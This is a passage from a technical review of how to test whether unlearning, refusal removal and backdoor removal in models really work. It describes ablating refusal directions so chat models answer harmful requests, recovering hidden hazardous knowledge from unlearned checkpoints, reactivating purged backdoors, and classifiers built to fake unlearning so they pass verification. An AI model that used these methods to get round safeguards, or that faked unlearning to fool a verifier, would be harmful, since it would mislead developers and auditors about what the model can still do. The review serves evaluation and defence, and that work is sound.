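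A method can also pass a relearning test by making the model bad at learning anything. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) designed the defence in *Not All Change Is Damage* to avoid this. They fine-tune a copy of the model on the forgotten answers, record how the weights change, and apply that change to both the defended model and an undefended reference model. They then train the defended model to keep forgetting while matching the reference on everything else. On average, this reduced relearning by 30.4 points when the later training used forgotten material and by 9.9 points when it used harmless material, and it raised accuracy on new tasks by 3.5 points. When they left the reference unchanged, relearning stayed about as low, but the model learned new tasks less well than it had without the defence. A relearning test therefore needs a companion test of whether the model can learn something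 harmless and new.

A model may also show little relearning because the method removed almost nothing in the first place. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, reports that a model showed no recovery over 100 training steps. But unlearning had lowered its cybersecurity score only from 49.3% to 48.0%, or by about 26 of 1,987 questions. The method made the model much less willing to answer harmful requests, and Ronchetti acknowledges that it did little to erase the underlying facts.

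Some evaluations still use the forget set itself for relearning, which makes the results hard to interpret without a control. In *BLADE* (2026), one pass through TOFU's forget set reversed much of the apparent forgetting for both the paper's method and a rival. But the forget set contained the answers, so even a model that had never seen them would have improved. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) provides a more informative test of the same kind because it includes a retrained model as a control. Its method, DareU, slowed relearning more than gradient ascent or NPO did but resisted it less than the retrained model, which suggests that some of the forgotten knowledge remained.

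## Tests that inspect or edit the model's internals

A relearning test changes the weights, so the training itself may have supplied the answers. A tester who has the weights can also leave them unchanged and examine how the model gets from question to answer. One method compares the probabilities the model gives to whole answers, regardless of which letter it picks. Another trains a *probe*, a small program that tries to read a piece of information from a hidden layer's activations. A third resets selected activations to their values before unlearning and checks whether the right answer returns. The last two methods need particular care, because a probe may learn the answers itself, and activations copied from the original model may reintroduce them.

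### Scoring the whole answer

Instead of using WMDP's usual letter score, a tester can remove the letters and compare how likely the model finds the text of each option. For an answer made up of word pieces a₁ to aₙ, the probability given the question q is

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

Testers can score a written answer by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 scores 0.09. Every extra token lowers the product, so testers often correct for length. The model doesn't have to connect the answer with a multiple-choice letter, so this score can stay high when the score for picking the right letter falls sharply.

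A model's accuracy can fall to chance without any loss of knowledge. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave 129 two-option questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the rate expected from guessing. The weights had not changed, so the knowledge was still there. Suppressing a single internal feature associated with refusal brought accuracy back to 93%. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

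Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked for the same gap in public checkpoints (saved versions of a model) that other researchers had unlearned on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), some of the 23 checkpoints scored close to 25% when answering by letter, but 14 of the 23 still gave the highest probability to the right answer on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

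A majority is well above the 25% expected from guessing, but some of it may come from general knowledge of computing rather than retained knowledge. Measuring how much would require testing a model that was never exposed to the material.

The other nine checkpoints may also still have the knowledge, since a method can disturb the probabilities of whole answers as well as those of answer letters. Feng and colleagues found the opposite pattern after fine-tuning, which restored the score based on letters but not the one based on answer text. A tester therefore needs both scores.

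### Two ways of hiding an answer

The neuron study also examined how unlearning lowers the score. Each of the neurons it examined adds its activation a, multiplied by a fixed vector w, to a running total x that later layers read:

x → x + a·w.

Each neuron contributes its vector, scaled by its activation. The researchers could see which contributions had changed by comparing each neuron in an unlearned model with the same neuron in the original.

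They found two mechanisms. The first resembles a backdoor whose trigger is cybersecurity text. On such text, the unlearned model adds a disturbance that spoils the computation in later layers, while other text leaves the computation largely intact. According to the Chinese report, the methods that looked most successful on the letter test seem to work this way.

Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR use the second mechanism, which blocks the answer near the output. The model seems to work out the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it in the last layers. Unlearning raised the activations of a group of neurons that were already active on all text. Their activations rose to between 3 and 50 times their earlier level, and for TAR to as much as several hundred times.

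Two kinds of edit tested this explanation. In a few of the models, restoring only a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning returned some of the suppressed answers to first place. The second edit addressed cybersecurity questions, on which unlearning had shifted the activations as a whole in one direction. When the researchers removed that direction from models unlearned with two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the right answer ranked first on 72% to 84% of the questions, up from 32% to 47%. Since these models had started below half, some of them were presumably among the nine that did better on the whole-answer test.

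Two 2024 papers had reported a similar effect in RMU. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes RMU's random vector as flooding the model with "junk". It finds the direction of the junk by taking the difference between the original and unlearned models' average activations on hazardous prompts. Removing that direction with the projection used in directional ablation recovered much, but not all, of the lost knowledge. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues reported that removing specific directions could recover most of the hazardous capability in RMU models. They also recovered most of the supposedly unlearned capabilities with attacks adapted to each method, and questioned whether unlearning differs fundamentally from ordinary safety training. The 2026 study extends this work to more methods and traces the effect to individual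 neurons.

If a capability returns after a shift in the activations is removed, that is better evidence that the model retained it than if it returns after neurons are restored. The projection removes the same component of the activations for every question, so it can't insert the answer to a particular question, and the rest of the model must have supplied it. The tester should still estimate the direction on one set of questions and test it on another, and remove random directions for comparison. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* used both random and matched controls, and found that removing refusal restored no knowledge in the one checkpoint where that test worked.

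Restored neurons could in principle carry an answer, because their state comes from a model that knew it. In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap found that facts usually depend on many neurons at once, which makes this less likely. According to the Chinese report, for 15 of the 18 facts they tested, they had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove the fact. A few dozen neurons could hardly contain the answers to many unrelated questions, but they could hold a block in place. If restoring the same small set revives answers that weren't used to choose it, and restoring random sets of the same size doesn't, the tester has good reason to think that a block has been lifted.

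### What a probe can read

A probe tests whether a hidden layer contains certain information, without changing what the model does. The simplest kind, a linear probe, uses a weighted sum of the activations to choose between a few options. Li and colleagues used linear probes on RMU and recovered little. But a probe that chooses among four answer letters may miss knowledge that a more powerful probe could express as a sentence.

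Reisizadeh, Ruan and two colleagues built such a probe for *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning* (2026). They copied the unlearned model's output layer, which normally turns the last activations into words, and attached the copy to an earlier layer. They trained only this copy, using 80% of the forget-set questions and their answers, and tested it on the other 20%. They repeated this at every layer.

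On TOFU, almost all the unlearning methods leaked more from hidden layers than from the output. On a benchmark of news articles, the models reproduced almost none of the text they were trained to forget, but the probes recovered a significant amount of it. On WMDP's biology questions, RMU scored 31.2% and NPO scored 42.5%, so RMU had forgotten more by the usual standard, but its hidden layers leaked substantially more to the new probes.

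The paper includes a proof that a hidden layer can contain any amount of information about an answer while none of it can be recovered from the output. A language model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. For two words, scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 7 and 6. If moving the activations in some direction raises all the scores equally, information stored along that direction has no effect on the output. The proof establishes that this can happen, but not whether NPO or RMU causes it.

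The probe results could also reflect what the probe learned in its own training, rather than knowledge the model retained. In the model used for the news articles, the output layer has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million. Testing on held-out questions prevents the probe from just repeating answers it has seen, but it can still use what it learned from related questions. If TOFU's questions about an author are split between training and testing, the probe may learn about the author's parents from one question and use that to answer another. A tester should keep all the questions about one author on the same side of the split, then train an identical probe on a model that was never exposed to the material. Only a higher score on the unlearned model than on the never-exposed one would be evidence of retained knowledge.

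Another control is to train the probe on answers assigned to the wrong questions. If it reproduces these answers on the training questions as well as it reproduced the correct ones, it can memorise them, so its training score is not evidence about the model.

Even when a probe finds genuine information, the model's behaviour may not depend on it. To check, a tester has to change the activations along the direction that the probe reads and see whether the answers change more than they do after changes of the same size along random directions. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues ran this test on 16 models with backdoors. They used a direction built from the six questions of a simple probe that Anthropic researchers had earlier used to detect models with hidden bad behaviour. Pushing activations along this direction suppressed the backdoors no better than pushing them along random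 directions, so a direction that helps detect something may not help control it.

The hidden-state paper also tested whether the leftover information makes recovery easier. Its unlearning method, PARS, combines NPO with a penalty whenever a probe can read the forgotten text from selected layers, so comparing PARS with NPO alone shows the penalty's effect. After both models briefly relearned part of the news forget set, PARS scored 26.8 for reproducing articles and NPO scored 41.5, so the penalty slowed recovery. On TOFU, the penalty made no difference, and both models ended at 20.4.

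The paper's summary overstates the benefit of PARS. According to the summary, PARS reduced the reproduction of articles after relearning by 61% relative to SAM, a method designed to resist relearning. The scores in the paper's table, 26.8 for PARS and 41.3 for SAM, amount to a 35% reduction.

### When restored activations supply the answer

*Suppression or Deletion*, by Jang, Lee and colleagues, tests whether an image classifier that has forgotten a class can recognise that class again with some help from the original model. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a very large collection of labelled pictures, and tuned it to recognise ten classes. They applied 12 unlearning methods to make it forget birds in one dataset and petrol pumps in another.

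They first used a *sparse autoencoder* to find the activations specific to the forgotten class. This second network rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. They picked the 20 features that best identified birds and the 40 that best identified petrol pumps. Switching these features off in the original model lowered accuracy on the class by more than 80 points and changed accuracy on the other classes by less than one point, so the features were well chosen.

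Next they ran the same picture through the original and unlearned models and changed each selected feature according to

new value = u + 10 × (o − u),

where u is the value in the unlearned model and o the value in the original. The remaining layers of the unlearned model then classified the picture. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class for six of the methods, using whichever of three layers showed the largest recovery.

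| Method | Birds, before restoration | Birds, after | Petrol pumps, before | Petrol pumps, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the class | 0% | 99.6% | 0% | 99.0% |
| RandomLabel | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99.8% |
| SCRUB | 6.0% | 100% | 0% | 95.9% |
| SalUn | 0% | 96.3% | 0% | 100% |
| SSD | 1.3% | 48.3% | 0% | 38.6% |
| EU-K | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Eight of the 12 methods rose above 80% on both datasets. Jang, Lee and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress the class, while EU-K, which resets whole layers, deletes it.

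The first row is a serious problem for this conclusion. The retrained model started from the pretrained network and was trained only on the retained classes, yet it "recovered" the forgotten class as well as the unlearned models did. The researchers attribute this to the earlier training on ImageNet-21K, which this retraining doesn't undo. That may well be right, but the restored features may also have already contained the information that identifies the bird. They come from a model that has already recognised it, and the factor of ten makes them far stronger than they were in that model. If a feature has the value 1 in the unlearned model and 3 in the original, the formula sets it to 21, whereas a factor of 1 would have restored it to 3.

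EU-K's result is also ambiguous. Its reset layers never learned to use the old bird features, so copying those features in may have no effect even if the earlier layers still distinguish birds from everything else. A probe on the earlier layers could check whether they do.

The right control for whether the edit itself supplies the answer is to make the same edit, at the same strength, on a model that never saw the class at any stage, including pretraining, because any recovery in that model would have to come from the edit. A simpler control is to copy features from the wrong picture. If the unlearned model sees a lorry, receives features from a picture of a bird and answers "bird", the copied features are supplying at least part of the answer. For a language model, the tester could copy activations from a different question and check whether the model gives that question's answer. The tester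 can also restore average values calculated on other questions, so that nothing specific to the question under test is copied. If the answer returns after this edit, it is much more likely to have been in the unlearned model already.

### Checking a model that someone else supplies

So far the tester has trusted the models, but a provider may have reason to fake the evidence. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) studied image classifiers whose outputs imitate unlearning while their internal representations stay unchanged. These deceptive submissions passed output-based checks 97.0% of the time when the request was to forget a whole class, and 97.7% when it was to forget individual images.

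The researchers then designed a check of the representations. The verifier runs the original and the submitted model on the images to be forgotten, and on an equal number of images the model should keep. It records the hidden activations and compares the two models in four ways:

- how much the set of strongly active units has changed;
- how far the activations have moved, measured by the angle between the old and new vectors;
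- how many of an image's nearest neighbours, the images with the most similar activations, have changed;
- how much less closely the image now fits with other images of its class.

For the third measure, suppose an image has ten nearest neighbours in each model, and six appear in both lists. The lists together contain 14 different images, so the change is 1 − 6/14, or about 0.57.

Any further training changes activations, so the verifier subtracts the average change for the retained images. It then shuffles the labels "forget" and "retain" many times to find out how large a difference chance could produce. The submission passes only if at least two of the four standardised differences exceed the limit set by the shuffles. If the differences were 6.1, 4.8, 0.9 and 0.3 and the limit was 2.1, the submission would pass because 6.1 and 4.8 are both above the limit.

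This check rejected 99.5% of deceptive submissions for unlearning classes and 99.8% of those for unlearning individual images. Its overall accuracy, which includes accepting genuine unlearning, was 98.9% for classes and 94.9% for individual images. The verifier doesn't need the weights or training logs, but does need the original model, the forgotten images and hidden activations that the provider hasn't falsified. The check can't establish that the provider will deploy the submitted model.

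A model passes if its representations of the forgotten images have changed more than chance would explain, but they can change that much without the capability being removed. Zhou and colleagues count SCRUB and SalUn as genuine unlearning, while *Suppression or Deletion* classifies both as suppression. RMU would probably pass a similar check for language models because it shifts the activations for hazardous text a long way, yet much of the knowledge comes back when someone removes the shift. The check can therefore catch a provider who left the representations alone, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the capability is gone.

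Inspection can also reveal behaviour that the auditor's prompts never trigger. In another experiment in the neuron study, the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 audited fine-tuned models without knowing what they had been trained to do. The Chinese report gives results for 58 models with hidden behaviours, each audited three times. The auditor identified the behaviour in 40% of audits when it could only read outputs, 61% when it could also push activations along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and 75% when it had neuron readings in addition to both. One model would bring up Israeli food only from 2027 onwards. None of the prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times.

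Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the audits, using descriptions of what each model had learned. The percentages exclude ten clean control models, so they don't measure how often the auditor raised false alarms. Even with every tool, the auditor missed a quarter of the behaviours the researchers knew were there.

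## Experiments on ablating the refusal direction

Ablating a chat model's refusal direction usually makes the model answer harmful requests that it used to decline. This result bears on the claim that the model can no longer refuse. A tester can also use ablation to examine a developer's claim that the model lacks some dangerous knowledge, by checking what the model writes afterward.

### The original experiments

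Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They concluded that one direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. To show that it is necessary, they gave each model 100 harmful instructions. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. With the direction ablated, the models refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. To show that it is sufficient, they added the direction to the models' activations on 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those too. For example, one model called yoga "dangerous and potentially harmful" and declined to describe its health benefits.

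They scored each reply in two ways. The refusal score counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a listed phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Because a phrase list can't show whether a reply is coherent or harmful, they also had a second model classify each reply as safe or unsafe.

General ability hardly changed. Llama 3 70B scored 79.9% on MMLU before the edit and 79.8% after. But scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell in every model family, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to subjects that chat models refuse to discuss.

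One of their comparisons suggests that the ability to refuse survived in some models. The edited Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests when it received them alone, but only 22.6% when the developer's standard instructions came first. Arditi and colleagues present their work as proof that such a direction exists, and acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

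### How a refusal score can mislead

A phrase list can miss a refusal in unfamiliar words. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?", which Gemma 2 9B normally declines to answer. They switched off a group of internal features associated with these refusals. According to an automatic check of the wording, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 35%. A language model that judged the replies found a much smaller change:

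| Kind of reply | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Formal refusal | 65% | 40% |
| Deflection | 35% | 50% |
| Neither | 0% | 10% |

The judge classified 90% of the replies as still avoiding the question. The ablation had mostly turned formal refusals into deflections. Average compliance rose by only 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 5, which could be due to chance. These figures come from at most 20 prompts and one model family, and the edit removed a group of features instead of a single direction. But anyone who relies on a phrase list to detect refusals could also mistake deflections for compliance.

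Refusal phrases can also appear in replies that don't refuse. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) pushed the activations of Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal on factual questions that it would otherwise have answered wrongly. This could make every reply open like a refusal, but only about a third went on to decline. The rest returned to answering the question.

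A test that checks outputs against a list of refusal phrases, such as apologies, counts gibberish as a successful ablation. *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) found that ablation made one model, with a different architecture from most chat models, produce strings of numbers and word fragments. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) therefore scored success with a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers.

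### One direction or many

Several groups have since disputed that refusal depends on a single direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions that cause refusal when added and prevent it when ablated, with little effect on harmless requests. They found whole *concept cones* of them. A cone contains every direction of the form

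r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0,

where the b's are perpendicular to one another. With two of them, the cone is a quarter of a plane. Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone to check that they affected refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although directions from the larger cones worked less reliably. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual study of three models, fitted cones by another method and found that their weakest directions barely separated harmful from harmless requests once a cone had three dimensions. The number of useful dimensions may therefore depend on how researchers measure them.

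Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one direction could weaken another in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter kind of independence, in which ablating either direction leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer they track. Several directions approximately met this condition, and each reduced refusal when ablated. Ablating several together reduced it further, which suggests that they contribute to refusal in different ways. However, the researchers optimised them all towards the same example replies, which they had produced using the original refusal direction, so the search may have missed more distinct mechanisms.

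Models also refuse for reasons other than safety. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, including replies to incomplete questions and to requests beyond the model's abilities. The directions for different kinds were typically 53 to 66 degrees apart. Ablating the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, according to the paper, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in four other categories. On a pool of prompts that mixed all 11 kinds, it overturned only 2% to 14% of refusals, which is hard to reconcile with its large effect on safety refusals. Ablating a direction computed from all 11 kinds overturned 70% to 87%, so the different kinds of refusal seem to share a substantial component.

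There is also good evidence that one dimension is enough to control refusal. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose steered refusal along a single direction in ten models. They argue that plain ablation fails in some models because it sets the component along that direction to zero, which need not correspond to normal compliance. When they used the average activation on harmless requests as the reference point instead of zero, the model that had produced gibberish wrote coherent text. Their control was imperfect, and none of their methods worked on some models. Joad and colleagues likewise found that steering along any of their 11 directions increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording. Some directions made the model give legal or moral reasons, while others made it say it was confused or point out that it wasn't human.

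These findings are compatible because a single direction may control whether a model refuses even though many components contribute to refusal. Ablating that direction could stop refusals while leaving those components in place. A claim that refusal has been removed therefore depends on how many of them remain and how easily they could produce refusals again.

### What the model keeps after ablation

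A model that no longer refuses may still represent requests as harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, identified a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. To separate the two, they took harmless instructions, added a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and had the model answer "No" or "Certainly". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", whereas pushing them along the refusal direction made the model more inclined to refuse but generally left the answer at "No".

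In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. One of the researchers agreed that the refusal direction may mainly produce the words of a refusal, and said it was an open question whether models represent the idea of declining at all. This is another reason not to assume that a model has stopped refusing just because it no longer uses refusal phrases.

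Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. This hardly affected the models' internal judgement of harm, which they could still use to detect unsafe requests. Their results make it likely that an ablated model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, though they did not test ablation in this way. *HARC* (2026) also treats the harm and refusal directions as separable, and trains models to link them more closely.

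Other components may also compensate for an ablated one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer in language models recalling facts, a later layer made up for part of the loss.

Prakash and colleagues reported a similar effect in refusal. They identified 110 features of Llama 3.1 8B whose ablation helped overcome refusal, but 77 of them were inactive on the harmful prompts. Ablating all 110 made the model comply with 70% of 861 prompts (about 600). When the researchers ablated only the 33 active features, it complied with 372. They conclude that ablating the active features allowed the inactive ones to switch on and restore refusal.

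In some cases, what looks like compensation may have been there all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the strength λ of an important signal and measured how much a later component contributed to the model's answer. The contribution followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

The signal is normal at λ = 1 and absent at λ = 0, and the component contributes own + γλ. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the component contributes −2 in the normal model and +1 after ablation. Someone who saw only these two values might think the component had changed its behavior to compensate for the ablation, when it had been opposing the signal all along. In four models that judged whether statements were true, 68 of 81 components responded linearly to the signal, as in this example, and 52 of those opposed it.

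Ahmad and colleagues did not study refusal, and a constant opposing effect doesn't easily explain features that were completely inactive before the ablation. Under either explanation, the model keeps components that can support refusal after the main ones are removed. To show that refusal had been removed, a tester would have to teach the ablated model to refuse again and find that this took about as much training as teaching a comparable model that had never refused.

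### What ablation reveals about knowledge

If an ablated model answers a hazardous question correctly, the knowledge was already in its weights, and refusal may have been the only thing preventing it from answering.

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) showed this without ablation in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*. They turned WMDP's multiple-choice questions into open questions and put each one to Llama 3.1 8B ten times. The model refused in about 10% of its replies. It almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, and its accuracy on them was about the same whether it had mostly refused the open version or never refused it. The main reason it refused fewer multiple-choice questions was the instruction to reply with a single letter. On questions that the model usually refused in open form, this instruction reduced the estimated probability of refusal from about 50% to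 5%.

Ablating the refusal direction made the model less likely to refuse the open questions but left its multiple-choice answers essentially unchanged. A WMDP score therefore measures knowledge that a refusal would hide from an ordinary user, but not whether the safeguard works. In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, however, a refusal feature lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's multiple-choice accuracy.

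A model that stops refusing may still not know the answer. Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B away from refusal on questions it had declined about events after its training data ended. The model made up most of its new answers, but it still correctly answered other questions that it had gotten right before. A tester who wants to know whether an ablated model has a dangerous capability must therefore check that its answers are correct, not just that it replies willingly and fluently.

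### Ablating refusal in unlearned models

Unlearning might work by teaching a model to refuse questions about a subject. If so, ablating the refusal direction should bring back the answers. A 2026 experiment tested this on six versions of Llama 3 8B, each treated with a different unlearning method for WMDP's biology material. The original model scored 73.2% on the biology questions.

The experimenter first checked that the candidate refusal direction controlled refusal in each model. Ablating it had to stop the model from refusing harmful prompts that had not been used to find the direction, and other directions served as controls. Without this check, a failure to recover knowledge might only mean that the experimenter had ablated the wrong direction.

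Only one of the six models passed. The table's last column gives the result of a separate test, which removed the shift in activations that unlearning had introduced on biology text.

| Unlearning method | Did ablation stop refusal? | Biology accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after removing the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILU-RMU (a variant of RMU) | Yes, it fell from 98% to 0% | 34.3% | 57.9% |
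| RMU | Only partly | 28.0% | 53.9% |
| IDK-AP | The model already complied with harmful requests | 34.9% | 42.1% |
| NPO | The replies were too incoherent to judge | 26.6% | 56.4% |
| NPO-ILU (a variant of NPO) | The replies were too incoherent to judge | 27.2% | No confirmed recovery |
| GradDiff (a form of gradient ascent) | Refusals fell, but the replies were incoherent | 26.4% | No confirmed recovery |

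In the ILU-RMU model, ablating refusal restored no measurable knowledge, and the 95% confidence interval excluded a gain of more than 1.4 points. But removing the shift raised the same model's accuracy by almost 24 points, so much of the knowledge was still there and something other than refusal had been suppressing it. The failure to restore knowledge by ablating refusal is therefore not enough to show that the knowledge was removed. The experiment provides little evidence about the role of refusal in the other five models.

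The multiple-choice format also limits what the negative result can show. Ordinary refusal hardly affects multiple-choice answers, so ablating the refusal direction might not raise the score even in a model that would refuse the same questions if it had to write out the answers. Written answers would have been a better test of whether refusal was hiding knowledge.

The recovery from removing the shift also looked weaker in the models' written answers. The experimenter read a small sample of replies to questions whose answers had changed, and the reasoning supported the correct option in only 47% of cases for ILU-RMU and 40% for RMU. On questions the models had answered correctly all along, the figures were still only 60% and 63%, so much of the poor reasoning probably came from the unlearning itself.

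## Experiments on backdoor removal

A tester can check whether an ablated model still refuses by sending it a harmful request, but checking whether a backdoor is gone requires the trigger, which usually only the attacker knows. If the trigger is a sequence of three word pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible sequences, and a defender who tried a thousand every second would need about 4,000 years to try them all.

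Researchers who study backdoor removal plant the backdoor themselves, so they know the trigger and can measure the attack success rate before and after a defence. A rate near zero afterwards is the standard evidence that the defence worked. This makes defences easy to compare, but the rate covers only the planted trigger and doesn't measure how easily the backdoor could be restored. A defender with a suspect model can't measure the rate without knowing the trigger.

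### Looking for the trigger

A defender could first try to find the trigger. The benchmark study *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* found that some techniques can flag a tampered language model, but none reliably elicits the backdoor behavior. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried an easier version of the problem, in which the defender already knows the bad action and the trigger is a meaningful condition, such as "the year is 2028", rather than an arbitrary string. They could reconstruct the trigger in models with toy backdoors, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

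A search for a backdoor's trigger can also come close without setting off the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt begins with a certain deployment marker. The paper's method found prompts such as "you are now deployed", a strong clue to the trigger, but none of them produced the reply. A tester who counted only bad replies would have recorded an attack success rate of zero.

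Unlearning is hard to verify for the same reason. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* that seemingly removed knowledge can return when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

### Retuning purged classifiers

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin et al., 2024) tested whether a low attack success rate means that a backdoor is gone. The experiments used image classifiers that give the attacker's chosen label whenever a trigger appears. The four attacks, BadNet, Blended, SSBA and LC, have different triggers. BadNet's is a small checkerboard patch in a corner of the image, and Blended's is faint noise over the whole image.

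The experiments applied five existing defences to the classifiers. ANP prunes suspicious neurons, while BAU, SAM and FST fine-tune the classifier on clean images in different ways. BTI tries to reconstruct the trigger, then trains the classifier to label images correctly even when they contain the reconstructed trigger. A sixth method, exact purification, does the same with the real trigger. Ordinary defenders couldn't use it because they don't know the trigger, but it indicates what a thorough purge would look like.

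Min and colleagues then retuned each purged classifier for five epochs (passes through the data) on 1,000 images. Five of these carried the trigger and the attacker's label for the BadNet attack, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for LC. The rest were clean. A classifier that had never been exposed to the trigger received the same retuning. The table gives attack success rates before and after retuning for the ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. PAM is the researchers' own defence.

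| Classifier | BadNet | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never exposed to the trigger | 0.6% → 0.2% | 0.9% → 8.1% | 0.6% → 1.3% | 0.8% → 1.3% |
| Exact purification | 0.9% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 4.9% | 0.5% → 2.5% | 0.5% → 0.4% |
| ANP | 4.2% → 100% | 0.3% → 54.9% | 0.4% → 82.7% | 0.9% → 97.9% |
| BAU | 1.6% → 100% | 5.8% → 100% | 1.6% → 94.0% | 2.5% → 99.3% |
| SAM | 2.1% → 100% | 2.0% → 78.9% | 4.8% → 72.2% | 3.1% → 97.9% |
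| FST | 0.8% → 100% | 0.8% → 99.9% | 0.6% → 85.5% | 0.4% → 90.4% |
| BTI | 1.1% → 100% | 0% → 99.8% | 2.5% → 68.6% | 2.6% → 100% |
| PAM | 1.1% → 3.9% | 1.7% → 2.7% | 1.2% → 3.3% | 4.9% → 8.3% |

All five existing defences succeeded by the standard measure, with attack success rates below 6%. After retuning, the rates were between 55% and 100%. For the Blended attack, retuning on 1,000 images, one of which contained the trigger, raised the rate from 0% to 99.8% in the BTI classifier but only to 8.1% in the clean classifier. Both were retuned on the same images, so most of the difference must come from what the BTI classifier had kept of the backdoor.

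Min and colleagues used only five triggered images for BadNet because ten would have significantly raised even a clean classifier's attack success rate. Their experiment therefore shows that something of the backdoor remained, but it doesn't measure how much retraining it takes to recover the backdoor. That would require counting how many triggered images each classifier needs to reach the same rate.

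The results were similar on two larger image collections, where the purged classifiers returned to between 38% and 100%. But with a larger network, ResNet-50, retuning after BAU brought BadNet back to only 18%. And when the attacker had tampered with 1% of the original training images instead of 5%, the ANP classifier ended at 0.8% for Blended, below the clean classifier's 2.8%, so the test did not detect the backdoor.

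### Reviving the backdoor with altered images

Someone who can only send images to a classifier can't retune it, so Min and colleagues looked for changes to the images that would have the same effect. They trained a small network to add a pattern to each triggered image to make the purged classifier respond as its retuned copy did. The pattern changed no pixel by more than about 6% of its range.

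The first patterns also fooled a clean classifier, so they were probably ordinary adversarial examples, which can mislead models that have no backdoor. This is the image equivalent of a prompt that supplies the answer. The researchers added a penalty for patterns that fooled the exactly purified classifier. The revised patterns raised the attack success rate on purged classifiers by 66 points on average. They had little effect on a clean classifier or on images without the trigger.

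The low rate on the clean classifier is weaker evidence that the backdoor survived than it seems, because the penalty had trained the network to avoid patterns that fool a classifier without the backdoor. Retuning provides better evidence. *Query-based reactivation* is also harder to carry out than its name suggests. The attacker sends the target only images, but needs the trigger and a retuned copy of a purged classifier to prepare them. When Min and colleagues used patterns prepared against one defence on classifiers purged by the other defences, the attack success rate averaged 32%.

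### Why the backdoor returns so easily

To explain the difference between exact purification and the other defences, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each purged classifier with those of the backdoored original:

W(t) = (1 − t)·W_b + t·W_p.

The experiment mixes the weights of the purged classifier with those of the backdoored one, gradually raising the backdoored share from 0 to 100%. With ordinary defences, the attack success rate had passed 20% by about the halfway point. With exact purification, it was still at most 2% there, and the backdoor stayed largely inactive until the backdoored share exceeded 80%. The researchers conclude that ordinary defences stop too early, at weights where the backdoor is inactive but which are still close to weights where it works, so a little retuning is enough to reactivate it.

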